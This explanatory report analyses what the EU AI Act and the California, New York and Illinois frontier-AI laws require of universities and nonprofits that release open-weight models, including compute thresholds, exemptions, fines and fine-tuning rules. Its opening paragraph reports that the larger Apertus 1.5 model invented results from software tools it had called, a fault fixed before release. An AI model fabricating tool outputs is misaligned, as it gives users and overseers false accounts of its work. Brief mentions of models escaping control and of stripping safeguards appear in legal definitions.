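Fifteen organizations tried out the Apertus 1.5 weights a month before release to see whether the models were ready for practical use. One of them, OnPrem.ai, traced a fault that made the larger model invent results from software tools it had called. The developers fixed the fault before the public release.

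Dangerous-capability tests are also the hardest kind to make public. Xu and colleagues count open weights, data, code, recipes and values among their principles, but they keep the criteria for their manual review private because these could help someone with bad intentions. They offer the full report only on request, and they publish the results in words, without the number of prompts or testers. That is a sensible precaution, but outsiders cannot simply repeat the most important tests. Outsiders would have to write their own, with the same specialist knowledge the developer needed, and then decide how much of what they found was safe to publish.

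## What does EU law require of a university or nonprofit that releases a model?

The developers of Apertus, Olmo 3 and BLOOM appear, from their compute figures, to have had no duty under the EU AI Act to test for dangerous capabilities. The Act requires these tests only for models that pose systemic risk, and all three used less training compute than the level at which it presumes that risk. If a model is below that level and is released under a suitable open licence, its developer's two main duties concern copyright and training data.

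The rules that apply to a university depend on whether its model is general-purpose, whether the university has placed it on the EU market, whether the release is excluded as research, whether the licence qualifies for the open-source exemption, and whether the model poses systemic risk. The market and research questions are the hardest, because the Act borrows its concepts from product law, and a university giving away a model does not look much like a manufacturer selling a product.

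### Is the model general-purpose?

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into other systems. The compute threshold of 10^23 operations comes from the European Commission's guidelines rather than this definition, and Apertus and Olmo 3 are both well above it.

The figure is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its developer used 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model below 10^23 could be. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

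The examples in the Commission's earlier draft included several smaller models that universities and research nonprofits had trained purely for research. The Commission decided that these were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover, so it changed the figure to 10^23. The change spares many small academic models, but not a 70-billion-parameter model trained by a university.

### Has the developer placed it on the market?

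A developer becomes a provider, with legal duties, when it places a model on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays for it. The Commission gives uploading a model to a public hub or repository as an example, and it regards the developer as the provider even when another organization hosts the file. If a consortium releases the model, its coordinator is usually the provider.

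It remains unclear whether a university's upload is a commercial activity. The word "commercial" must exclude some activities, or it would be redundant. The Commission refers developers to its Blue Guide, a 2022 handbook on EU product rules, which describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. A nonprofit can also do this. Under the guide, whether a supply is commercial depends on how regularly the supplier provides the product, the type of product and the supplier's intentions. Occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists normally don't count as commercial.

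On that approach, a doctoral student who uploads a single model alongside a paper has a good case for being outside the Act. The Apertus team has a weaker case because it plans regular updates and asked fifteen organizations to check that version 1.5 was ready for practical use. A court might still decide that a public university pursuing a public mission is not acting in a business context, but relying on that would be risky.

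The Act covers providers anywhere in the world that supply the EU market, so moving the project abroad does not help. A developer can instead try to exclude that market. Under the Commission's rule, when a developer first supplies its model to a company outside the EU, and that company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the developer is ordinarily still the provider. But the company becomes the provider if the developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU, including as part of other products.

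The rule is hard to apply to an ordinary open release, because Europeans can download a file from a public hub as easily as anyone else. The guidelines do not explain whether a sentence in the licence is enough to exclude the EU or whether the developer must also block European downloads. If the exclusion is valid, the duties pass to a company that may know little about how the model was trained.

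### Can a public download be solely for research?

Two provisions of the AI Act exclude research. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a university can experiment without taking on a provider's duties for every trial model, but this exclusion ends at release. Article 2(6) can still apply after release, but only if the developer built and supplied the model "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

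Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, argue that publishing a model may fall outside the research exemption in Article 2(6). "Putting into service" means supplying something directly to a user for first use, or using it oneself. Keeping a model in-house or giving it to a research partner fits that definition, but offering it to everyone on the internet probably doesn't. The wording is also inconsistent, because Article 2(6) mentions models while the Act's definition of putting into service mentions only complete AI systems.

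Wernick and Meding base part of their argument on a dictionary definition of research as systematic investigation. They reason that a scientist can finish an investigation without uploading anything, so the upload may not be research. This is the weaker part of their argument, because other scientists often cannot check a result about a model without the model. That is one reason major machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish their models. Wernick and Meding acknowledge this practice and want legislators to accommodate it.

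The words "sole purpose" are a bigger obstacle. An open licence lets a bank, for example, build a customer-service chatbot on the model. Even if the university intended the model only for research, it has knowingly supplied it for every other purpose the licence allows.

Recital 109, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, offers researchers better support for an exemption. It would spare people who develop or use models for scientific research or non-professional purposes from having to comply, while encouraging them to do so voluntarily, and it has no "sole purpose" condition. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, also says that models developed for research may be fully or partly exempt. But a recital can only help a court interpret the Act's articles, so it cannot create an exemption that they do not contain.

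The research exclusions probably cover a model that named researchers share among themselves, and may cover one released to accompany a paper. They are much less likely to cover a model that a university promotes for general use. Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, reports that stakeholders have asked for more detailed guidance on these exclusions. The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not clarify them. *Article 2*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of the amended text, shows changes to the rules on regulated products and personal data but none to either research exclusion.

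A university that puts a demonstration of its model online can also become subject to the Act's separate rules for AI systems because, as Wernick and Meding point out, a model with a user interface is an AI system. Since August 2026, for example, the operator of a public chatbot has generally had to make sure people know they are talking to a machine.

### What an open licence removes

A university that is a provider can still avoid some duties by releasing its model under a free and open-source licence. The European Commission explains which duties it can avoid.

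| Duty | General-purpose model | General-purpose model with a qualifying open licence | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
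| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model and reduce its risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure from attack | No | No | Yes |

The technical documentation must describe how the developer tested the model and what the results were. For models below the systemic-risk level, this requirement is the closest the Act comes to regulating tests, and the exemption removes it. The loss is fairly small, because the requirement doesn't oblige developers to look for dangerous capabilities.

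Legislators justified the exemption partly by arguing that open models are already transparent. That is reasonable for the model itself, but the copyright and training-data duties remain because a developer can publish weights while revealing almost nothing about the data used to train them.

To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission says a licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not meet this requirement.

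A research-only licence strengthens a university's claim that the release is purely scientific, but if regulators reject that claim, the university cannot fall back on the open-source exemption. A permissive licence weakens the claim but keeps the exemption available. For most universities the permissive licence looks safer, because the remaining duties are modest and a well-documented project such as Apertus has already done most of the work they require.

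Safety restrictions are harder to judge. The Commission accepts terms that forbid uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided that the terms are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular users. BLOOM's ban on exploiting minors should easily meet these conditions. Its ban on giving medical advice might not, since it covers helpful as well as dangerous advice. The question has some practical importance because BLOOM was released before August 2025, and the Act gives providers of such models until 2 August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain a model if doing so is impossible or disproportionately burdensome.

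Nonprofits also need to be careful about how they raise money. The exemption is unavailable if:

- commercial users must pay while academics use the model free
- users have to buy support or training to get access
- the model is available only on the developer's own site, behind a fee or alongside paid advertising
- users must hand over personal data, unless the developer uses it strictly for security and gains nothing from it

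A nonprofit could breach the last condition without realizing it. Some developers require people to give their name, employer and intended use before downloading a model. Collecting this information to vet users for safety is acceptable, but using it to show donors who has downloaded the model might not be.

Selling optional support or a premium version with extra features does not disqualify a developer as long as the free model remains fully usable. The Commission's examples of monetization do not include grants or donations, and counting them would be odd because the model's users pay nothing. Ai2's large award from Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation should therefore not disqualify it on its own.

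### What changes at 10^25 operations

No part of the open-source exemption applies to a model that poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* note that it can change this threshold without new legislation. The threshold was still 10^25 when *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) described the rules in November.

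The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The deadline can fall well before release. The Commission expects developers to estimate their total compute before the main training run begins, and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. A developer whose estimate is lower must keep tracking the total. The Commission treats later training by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the compute used counts toward the total even if the model gets a new version number.

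A university can argue in its notification that its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. This argument is promising because systemic risk depends on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission accepts that this standard rises over time. A model that crosses 10^25 in 2027 may be years behind the leading companies' models. The university could submit benchmark results and technical details to show this. Evidence such as Orange Cyberdefense's finding that Apertus 1.5 lagged well behind other open models at hacking might help, although the Commission would also want to know about the model's broader abilities.

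However, the university bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It also cannot argue that its safeguards make a highly capable model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as a reason to remove the classification. A university that wins must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

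The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing a systemic risk, based on criteria such as its tested capabilities, number of users or access to tools. This could matter for a university whose distilled model turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

Providers of systemic-risk models have four continuing duties, set out by the European Commission:

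- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack

A university could carry out the evaluations before release if it had enough money and expertise. The rest of the list is written for a company that keeps running its model. A university can't easily reduce risk after publication, because users hold their own copies, and it can report incidents only if somebody tells it what went wrong. Security is mainly useful before release, when a thief could take untested weights.

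The Commission can also request information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce risks or recall the model. A recall cannot remove copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so early notification is valuable mainly because it lets regulators act before release.

### The Code of Practice

The Act describes these duties in general terms. A voluntary Code of Practice turns them into specific commitments and gives providers that follow it a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists 12 commitments, 10 of them on safety and security. Those 10 are for systemic-risk models, though any provider may adopt them. The Code's transparency chapter does not apply to free and open-source models that pose no systemic risk.

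Under the safety chapter, a provider should bring in qualified, independent evaluators as well as doing its own tests. The two main exceptions to independent evaluation are when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model, and when the provider has made an early and serious search but found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

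The reference-model exception could save a university a great deal of money. The Apertus team has already compared its models with other developers' and used the results to justify release. But under the Code, the university would need good grounds for considering the reference model safe, not just evidence that a popular model is no safer than its own. It would also need to know enough about the reference model's abilities and safeguards to make a proper comparison, and few companies publish that much about their models.

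The Code also lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways and ask the EU's AI Office for support. Size depends on staff and turnover, so a small nonprofit laboratory might benefit, but a university with thousands of employees probably would not, even if only a dozen of them worked on the model.

Providers may reject the Code and comply by other means, but they must then explain why their methods are adequate. The Commission warns that they may also receive more requests for information and for access to the model. For a small team, writing its own safety framework could easily be more work than following the Code. The Commission has promised some leniency in the early period. It will take into account that the market for outside evaluators is still developing, and it offered particular consideration to providers that had not released a systemic-risk model before August 2025.

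### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any organization with a turnover below €500 million, however small. A nonprofit with an annual income of €10 million could be fined up to one and a half times that income.

An actual fine could be lower than the maximum, and one that destroyed a charity for publishing its training-data summary late would be hard to defend as proportionate. Wernick and Meding are right that universities can be liable, but the penalties of up to €35 million they mention are for prohibited uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, not for releasing an ordinary language model. Fining a large university would also require deciding how much of its income from grants and tuition counts as turnover.

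The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, and intends to use its formal powers when discussion fails. A university that answers letters and corrects mistakes is therefore unlikely to face a fine near the maximum. The maximum may still worry its lawyers enough to delay a release, which is a drawback even if nobody is ever fined.

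A fine that would be severe for Ai2 might have no effect on a volunteer project that has no bank account and nothing to pay with.

### How developers have responded

Few people who publish models mention the Act in their documentation. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues collected the public repositories created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible, and searched their documentation for references to the Act. Of more than 4.2 million documentation pages for models, datasets and demonstration apps, 1,394 (about 0.03%) contained a relevant mention. Two people classified the results independently and agreed about 95% of the time on these pages.

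Most of the mentions (1,129) were statements about compliance or responsibility, often only a sentence or two long. Some said only that compliance was up to users. Only nine pages claimed that the Act did not apply. One treated 10^23 operations as a threshold in the Act itself, but that figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

These numbers are poor evidence of lawbreaking. Many repositories hold small models or minor variations on someone else's, and fine-tuning makes a person a provider only if it uses more than about a third of the original model's training compute. The search would also have missed any developer who published a copyright policy and a data summary without naming the Act. The study shows that a regulator could learn little about compliance by reading Hugging Face.

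Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some developers rely on the open-source exemption. That would often be a mistake, because putting a file on Hugging Face does not satisfy the exemption's licence and documentation conditions. They cite earlier research in which only 37.8% of models on the site declared a machine-readable licence. A third of the model repositories in their own collection had no documentation page.

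Users have not made up for this by policing one another. The study found 15 discussions that alleged a violation, and one user started ten of them. Other users reported that person for spam in three cases, and repository owners hid two of the complaints. In another discussion, the owners of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said they had retired both models, partly to prepare for the Act's requirements.

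## What do US laws and bills require of a university or nonprofit that releases a model?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. These laws mainly require developers to publish information, and none specifies a test that a developer must run before release. Illinois will also require the largest developers to hire an auditor. A small nonprofit would have little to do under these laws, but a big private university could have a lot to do, because the heavier duties depend on a developer's total revenue, and a university can take in billions of dollars unrelated to AI.

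The laws only cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so they probably don't apply to any university or nonprofit yet. But a university that trained such a model would find it harder than in the EU to argue that its release isn't commercial. California and New York define deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes uploading it to Hugging Face for free. Sharing a model mainly so that others can evaluate it doesn't count, so a university could send early copies to outside testers before its publication duties began.

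### The three state laws

California's SB 53 replaced a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual audits and banned any release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. SB 53 does neither, and a State Assembly committee analysis described it as "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency".

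New York softened its law too. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendment, dated 27 March 2026 in LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026), copies much of SB 53 almost word for word. According to Gluck, the governor's changes also removed a ban on certain risky releases.

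Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. It generally follows the other two laws, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), but is the only one of the three to require an independent audit.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Enacted in 2026, with audits from 2028 |
| Compute trigger | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
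| Revenue trigger for the heavier duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Owed below $500 million | Basic transparency report, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Basic transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours | Basic transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Added above $500 million | Published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | The same, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs | The same as California, plus registration and an annual independent audit |
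| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Below $500 million in revenue

A smaller frontier developer must publish its transparency report no later than the day it releases the model. In California and New York, the report has to give:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it
- the release date
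- the languages and types of output the model supports
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on using it

An ordinary model card can satisfy this requirement, and Ai2 and the Apertus team already publish far more. Nothing on the list concerns danger, so a nonprofit could comply without running any safety tests.

Developers of any size must also avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that a model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's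 or user's control. The laws excuse honest mistakes that were reasonable. The rule should discourage developers from calling an untested model safe, but it still lets them say nothing about the model's safety.

Incident reporting rules don't fit open models well. One type of reportable incident is unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but anyone may download an open model. The developer would still have to report any catastrophe it knew its model had caused.

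California also protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. The protection therefore covers no one at a nonprofit without safety staff, and a volunteer might not count as an employee.

These duties are close to voluntary for a small developer, because the civil penalties in California and New York apply only to large frontier developers. A nonprofit with $50 million in revenue would break the law if it published no report, but neither law sets a fine for that. Whistleblower protection is the most enforceable of a small developer's duties, because California employees who suffer retaliation can sue and recover their legal fees. New York's regulator, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, can add reporting and publication requirements later.

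This leniency is defensible. In SB 53's findings, the legislature wrote that the state should track the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. If a nonprofit trains a dangerous model with more than 10^26 operations, the leniency will look like a mistake.

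### When a university counts as a large developer

California and New York both add the gross annual revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares its controlling owner. Neither law excludes tuition, research grants or hospital income. On a plain reading, a private university with $3 billion in revenue and a dozen people working on language models is a large frontier developer, with the same duties as OpenAI. A nonprofit laboratory with ten times as many AI researchers would have only the basic duties if its own revenue, and that of any organization controlling it, stayed below $500 million.

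The university would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the university decides which capabilities are dangerous, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights from theft and considers test results when deciding whether to release a model. The Illinois General Assembly's text includes the same topics. When the university released the model, its transparency report would have to summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

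This comes close to a duty to test. But as Gluck points out, neither California nor New York requires any specific test, and it is unclear how much testing is enough. The developer sets its own standard and faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first failure to meet it. Cautious university lawyers may therefore decide it is safest to promise very little in the framework.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). Pointing to other open models therefore wouldn't remove a risk from the legal definition, though the marginal-risk argument that Thinking Machines and the Apertus team used might still persuade a university's own release committee.

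Two bills from New York state senator Andrew Gounardes would make the frameworks more demanding. One, introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026), would set minimum standards for their contents. The other (New York State Senate) would add outside verification that developers follow their frameworks. Both cover large frontier developers, so they would not change the small nonprofit's duties.

The Illinois audit is enforceable, unlike a vague framework, but it mainly checks the developer rather than the model. The auditor examines whether the developer has met its legal obligations and whether its internal controls work. The developer pays the auditor, who must have technical expertise in AI safety. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer beyond this fee, which cannot depend on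 the result.

The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A university could therefore publish a model's weights before it has to hire an auditor.

A private university may have some hope of relief in California. The state's Department of Technology must recommend annually, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the law's main definitions, though only the legislature can change them. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the definition of "large frontier developer" is meant to cover "well-resourced" frontier developers. A university could fairly argue that its hospital's revenue is a poor measure of its AI laboratory's resources. The department must consider the views of academics and the open-source community, and it took comments until June 2026.

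### Public universities

All of these duties fall on a "person", a legal term that covers organizations as well as human beings. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines the term with a list that includes individuals, companies, associations and committees, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The word "nongovernmental" strongly suggests that the law does not apply to a state university, whatever it does with its model. The phrase about groups could cover an informal collaboration that never registered as an organization.

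SB 53 uses the word "person" without defining it, so it is unclear whether the law covers the University of California and other public universities. Other California laws mention public bodies when the legislature intends to include them. For example, a tax statute reproduced in CDTFA's *Laws, Regulations and Annotations* (2025) defines "person" to include cities, districts, the state and its agencies. A public university could argue that the legislature would have done the same in SB 53 if it had wanted to cover state institutions.

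One argument for covering state universities is that SB 53 is meant to protect the public from dangerous models, and a model is no safer because a state university trained it. The legislature also had universities in mind, since it praised California's "remarkable public and private universities" in the law's first finding. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full text, contains no academic exemption. The definition of "person" in a tax statute is fairly weak evidence of what the word means in an AI law, so a careful public university would publish the basic report anyway, which takes very little work.

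### New York's academic exemptions

New York exempts "accredited colleges and universities in New York State" to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. The exemption covers every duty, including the basic report and incident reporting.

The exemption is limited to universities "in New York State", words that both Gluck and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* leave out of their summaries. The limit matters to a university in Boston or Zurich because the Act covers any frontier model that someone develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, which probably includes an open model that New Yorkers can download. So Columbia could be exempt while a private university in Massachusetts that released an identical model for the same reasons had to comply. A university based elsewhere with a campus in Manhattan might try to claim the exemption, but it is unclear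 whether it would succeed.

It is also unclear what counts as "academic research". Training a model to study it should count. Publishing the weights so other scientists can check the results probably should too, and New York has no equivalent of the EU's "sole purpose" condition. Selling access to the model through a university company looks much less like research, and a free release for general use falls somewhere in between. The phrase "to the extent" suggests that a court could exempt a university's research and still apply the law to its commercial work on the same model.

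New York exempts Empire AI, its programme to give researchers access to large-scale computing, more completely than it exempts universities. New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024) describes a not-for-profit corporation, the consortium, that builds and manages a research institute at the University at Buffalo. The RAISE Act exempts both bodies whether or not they are doing academic research, but it does not mention the people who use their computers. A university in the state that trained a model there would have to rely on the ordinary academic exemption, and an independent nonprofit doing the same would have no exemption.

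California's SB 53 calls for the state's planned public computing cluster, CalCompute, to be part of the University of California if possible, but does not exempt the cluster or its users.

California's SB 53 has no explicit geographical limit, and Morrison Foerster thinks it may apply to developers outside the state. If so, Columbia could be exempt from New York's law and still have to publish a full safety framework under SB 53.

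### Transferring a model to another owner

The New York State Senate's version of the RAISE Act covered anyone who had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, whatever their revenue, with an exception for academic research. Under the Act's 2025 text, a developer could pass its responsibilities to a new owner by transferring full intellectual property rights in the model, including the right to resell it, and keeping none for itself. An earlier Senate draft used much the same wording for transfers.

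An ordinary open release would not have qualified, because a university that publishes weights under an open licence normally keeps its copyright or other rights and gives everyone permission to use the model. The clause would have mattered more to a university that sold its model outright to a start-up.

The 2026 amendment replaced the whole article and dropped the clause. A frontier developer is now a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, so a university or nonprofit cannot lose that status by giving the model away. The change also seems to have opened a gap. Suppose a New York university trains a model under the academic exemption and then sells it to a company that does no further training. The university was exempt during training, and the company has never trained a frontier model, so possibly neither has to publish anything. Under the old clause, the buyer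 would have been responsible. If the buyer fine-tunes the model, the answer depends on how the law counts modifications.

The switch from a computing-cost threshold to a revenue threshold also helped nonprofits. Under the 2025 text, a nonprofit that spent a very large grant on computing could have become a "large developer". Now it can become one only if it takes in more than $500 million a year.

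### Three developers above 10^26 operations

The results differ for three hypothetical developers. One is a private university with $3 billion in revenue, and another is a nonprofit with $50 million and no wealthy parent organization.

| Developer | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private university | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Nothing for academic research if the university is in New York; otherwise much the same as California, plus registration | If the law covers it, the same as California, plus registration and an annual audit |
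| Public university | Unclear, because SB 53 does not define "person" | Probably nothing, because "person" means nongovernmental bodies | Depends on the definition of "person" |
| Nonprofit that is not a college | Publish a basic report and disclose incidents | Publish a basic report and disclose incidents | Publish a basic report and disclose incidents |

Illinois's AI safety law generally follows those of California and New York, but those two states differ on academic exemptions, so the resemblance doesn't settle how Illinois treats universities. A university based in another state may still be subject to the law. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* reports that it applies even if only part of the development, deployment or operation takes place in Illinois.

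The requirements in these laws and bills depend only loosely on how dangerous a model is. The same weights could be subject to an audit, a one-page report or no obligations, depending on who published them and where.

### Federal policy and bills

Federal policy does not currently fill the gaps. An executive order issued in June 2026 directs federal agencies, and a testing framework released in August is voluntary, so neither binds universities or nonprofits. Press accounts say the framework leaves out open-weight models. If so, a university that wanted help testing an open release could not count on getting it through the framework.

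Several proposals in Congress would create binding duties, but none is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first published a broad discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws. The draft uses the same 10^26 threshold, but a developer would also need a certain level of revenue to count as a frontier developer at all. A small nonprofit could therefore train a model of any size without having to file even the basic report that California requires. Covered developers could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

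In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced one part of that draft as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. These requirements resemble those in the Illinois law and would raise the same problem for universities if Congress counts their total revenue.

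Unlike the California and New York laws, the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) also includes a definition that depends on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each would be. Open developers might welcome this, since they could count access for researchers and speakers of neglected languages among the benefits. But a small chance of disaster is very hard to estimate, and a developer that believes in openness is not the best judge of whether its own release is worth the risk. News reports in November 2026 described a reworked version of the bill, so universities should not plan around the July wording.

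A federal law could also remove state duties. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress overrode the state laws and regulated only frontier developers above a revenue minimum, a small nonprofit could lose its few existing obligations and gain no new ones.

A separate Senate draft would go further by letting the government block releases. That power would be far more useful for an open model than an audit or a fine, but the government would have to learn about the model before its release. It would also be a serious power to hold over a university, whose researchers could lose months of work, and perhaps the freedom to publish, because of tests that experts still dispute.

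## When does fine-tuning make a university or hobbyist responsible for a model?

In the EU, fine-tuning almost never makes a university or hobbyist responsible for a model. The European Commission treats someone who modifies another developer's model as a provider only if the change is significant. The main sign of a significant change is that the extra training used more than a third as much compute as the original training, which for a large open model can mean trillions of tokens. This usually exempts even those who remove a model's safeguards, which can take minutes. California and New York count later modifications differently, and on a broad reading of their laws, a graduate student could become a frontier developer.

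### The one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when a person who changes somebody else's model becomes its provider. The European Commission's guidelines answer this with an idea from product law, where a thorough overhaul can turn an old product into a new one. A downstream modifier, meaning someone who is neither the original provider nor acting on its behalf, becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission expects a modification to be that significant if it used more than a third of the original training compute.

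The consultation draft treated the one-third compute threshold as closer to a fixed rule. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of that draft with the final guidelines, notes that the final version calls the threshold an "indicative criterion", so a smaller change could in principle still make someone a provider. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* tells developers that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. A hobbyist who read only the FAQ would reasonably take the threshold to be the whole test.

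The arithmetic is simple for the larger Apertus model, whose 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens give about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula:

one-third line: 6.3 × 10^24 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

further tokens needed: 2.1 × 10^24 ÷ (6 × 70 × 10^9) ≈ 5 trillion

Fine-tuning all the parameters on 1 billion tokens would use 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or one five-thousandth of the threshold. Many hobbyists adjust only a small part of a model, which takes even less compute.

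When someone retrains every parameter, the parameter count cancels out, so the rule depends on whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. The Commission chose a relative threshold because, under a fixed limit on operations, a person modifying a large model would reach the limit sooner than a person training a small one on the same data.

If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model's training took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

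| Original model | Line for a modifier (FLOP) | Further tokens needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10^23 | 2 trillion |
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 1.3 × 10^23 | 122 billion |
| 70 billion parameters, compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 79 billion |
| 70 billion parameters, compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.9 trillion |

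Both fallback figures are strict because they assume the smallest original model that would normally belong in its category. The threshold for an undocumented 70-billion-parameter model is 63 times lower than the one for Apertus. This is a little unfair to the modifier, who faces the lower threshold because someone else did not document the model, but reaching it still takes 79 billion tokens of fine-tuning, which is a great deal.

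### What counts toward the third

Whether fine-tuning makes someone responsible for a model can depend on which computing operations they count, and the European Commission has two ways of counting them. For a model without systemic risk, it counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, or when deciding whether a model has it, the Commission counts nearly all compute that added to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data.

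Reinforcement learning is hard to fit into this scheme. The annex to the guidelines doesn't mention it by name, although it lets developers exclude the compute used to train reward models, which score a model's attempts. Under the narrow method, the compute used for training updates counts, but the compute used to generate attempts probably doesn't, because generating an attempt changes no parameters. Under the broad method, both should count.

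For INTELLECT-2, generating attempts took about four times as much compute as training on them. The broad method, which counts both, therefore gives a total about five times that of the narrow method, which counts only training. If Prime Intellect could not work out how much compute Alibaba had used for the underlying model, QwQ-32B, and that model posed no systemic risk, the threshold for responsibility would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. By the narrow method, the project would reach that threshold after training on about 170 billion tokens.

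Merging the weights of two compatible models takes very little computation, but the Commission adds together the compute used for both when it assesses systemic risk. Someone who merged two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would have a model with a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the systemic-risk threshold, after doing almost no training. It is unclear whether that person would be the provider.

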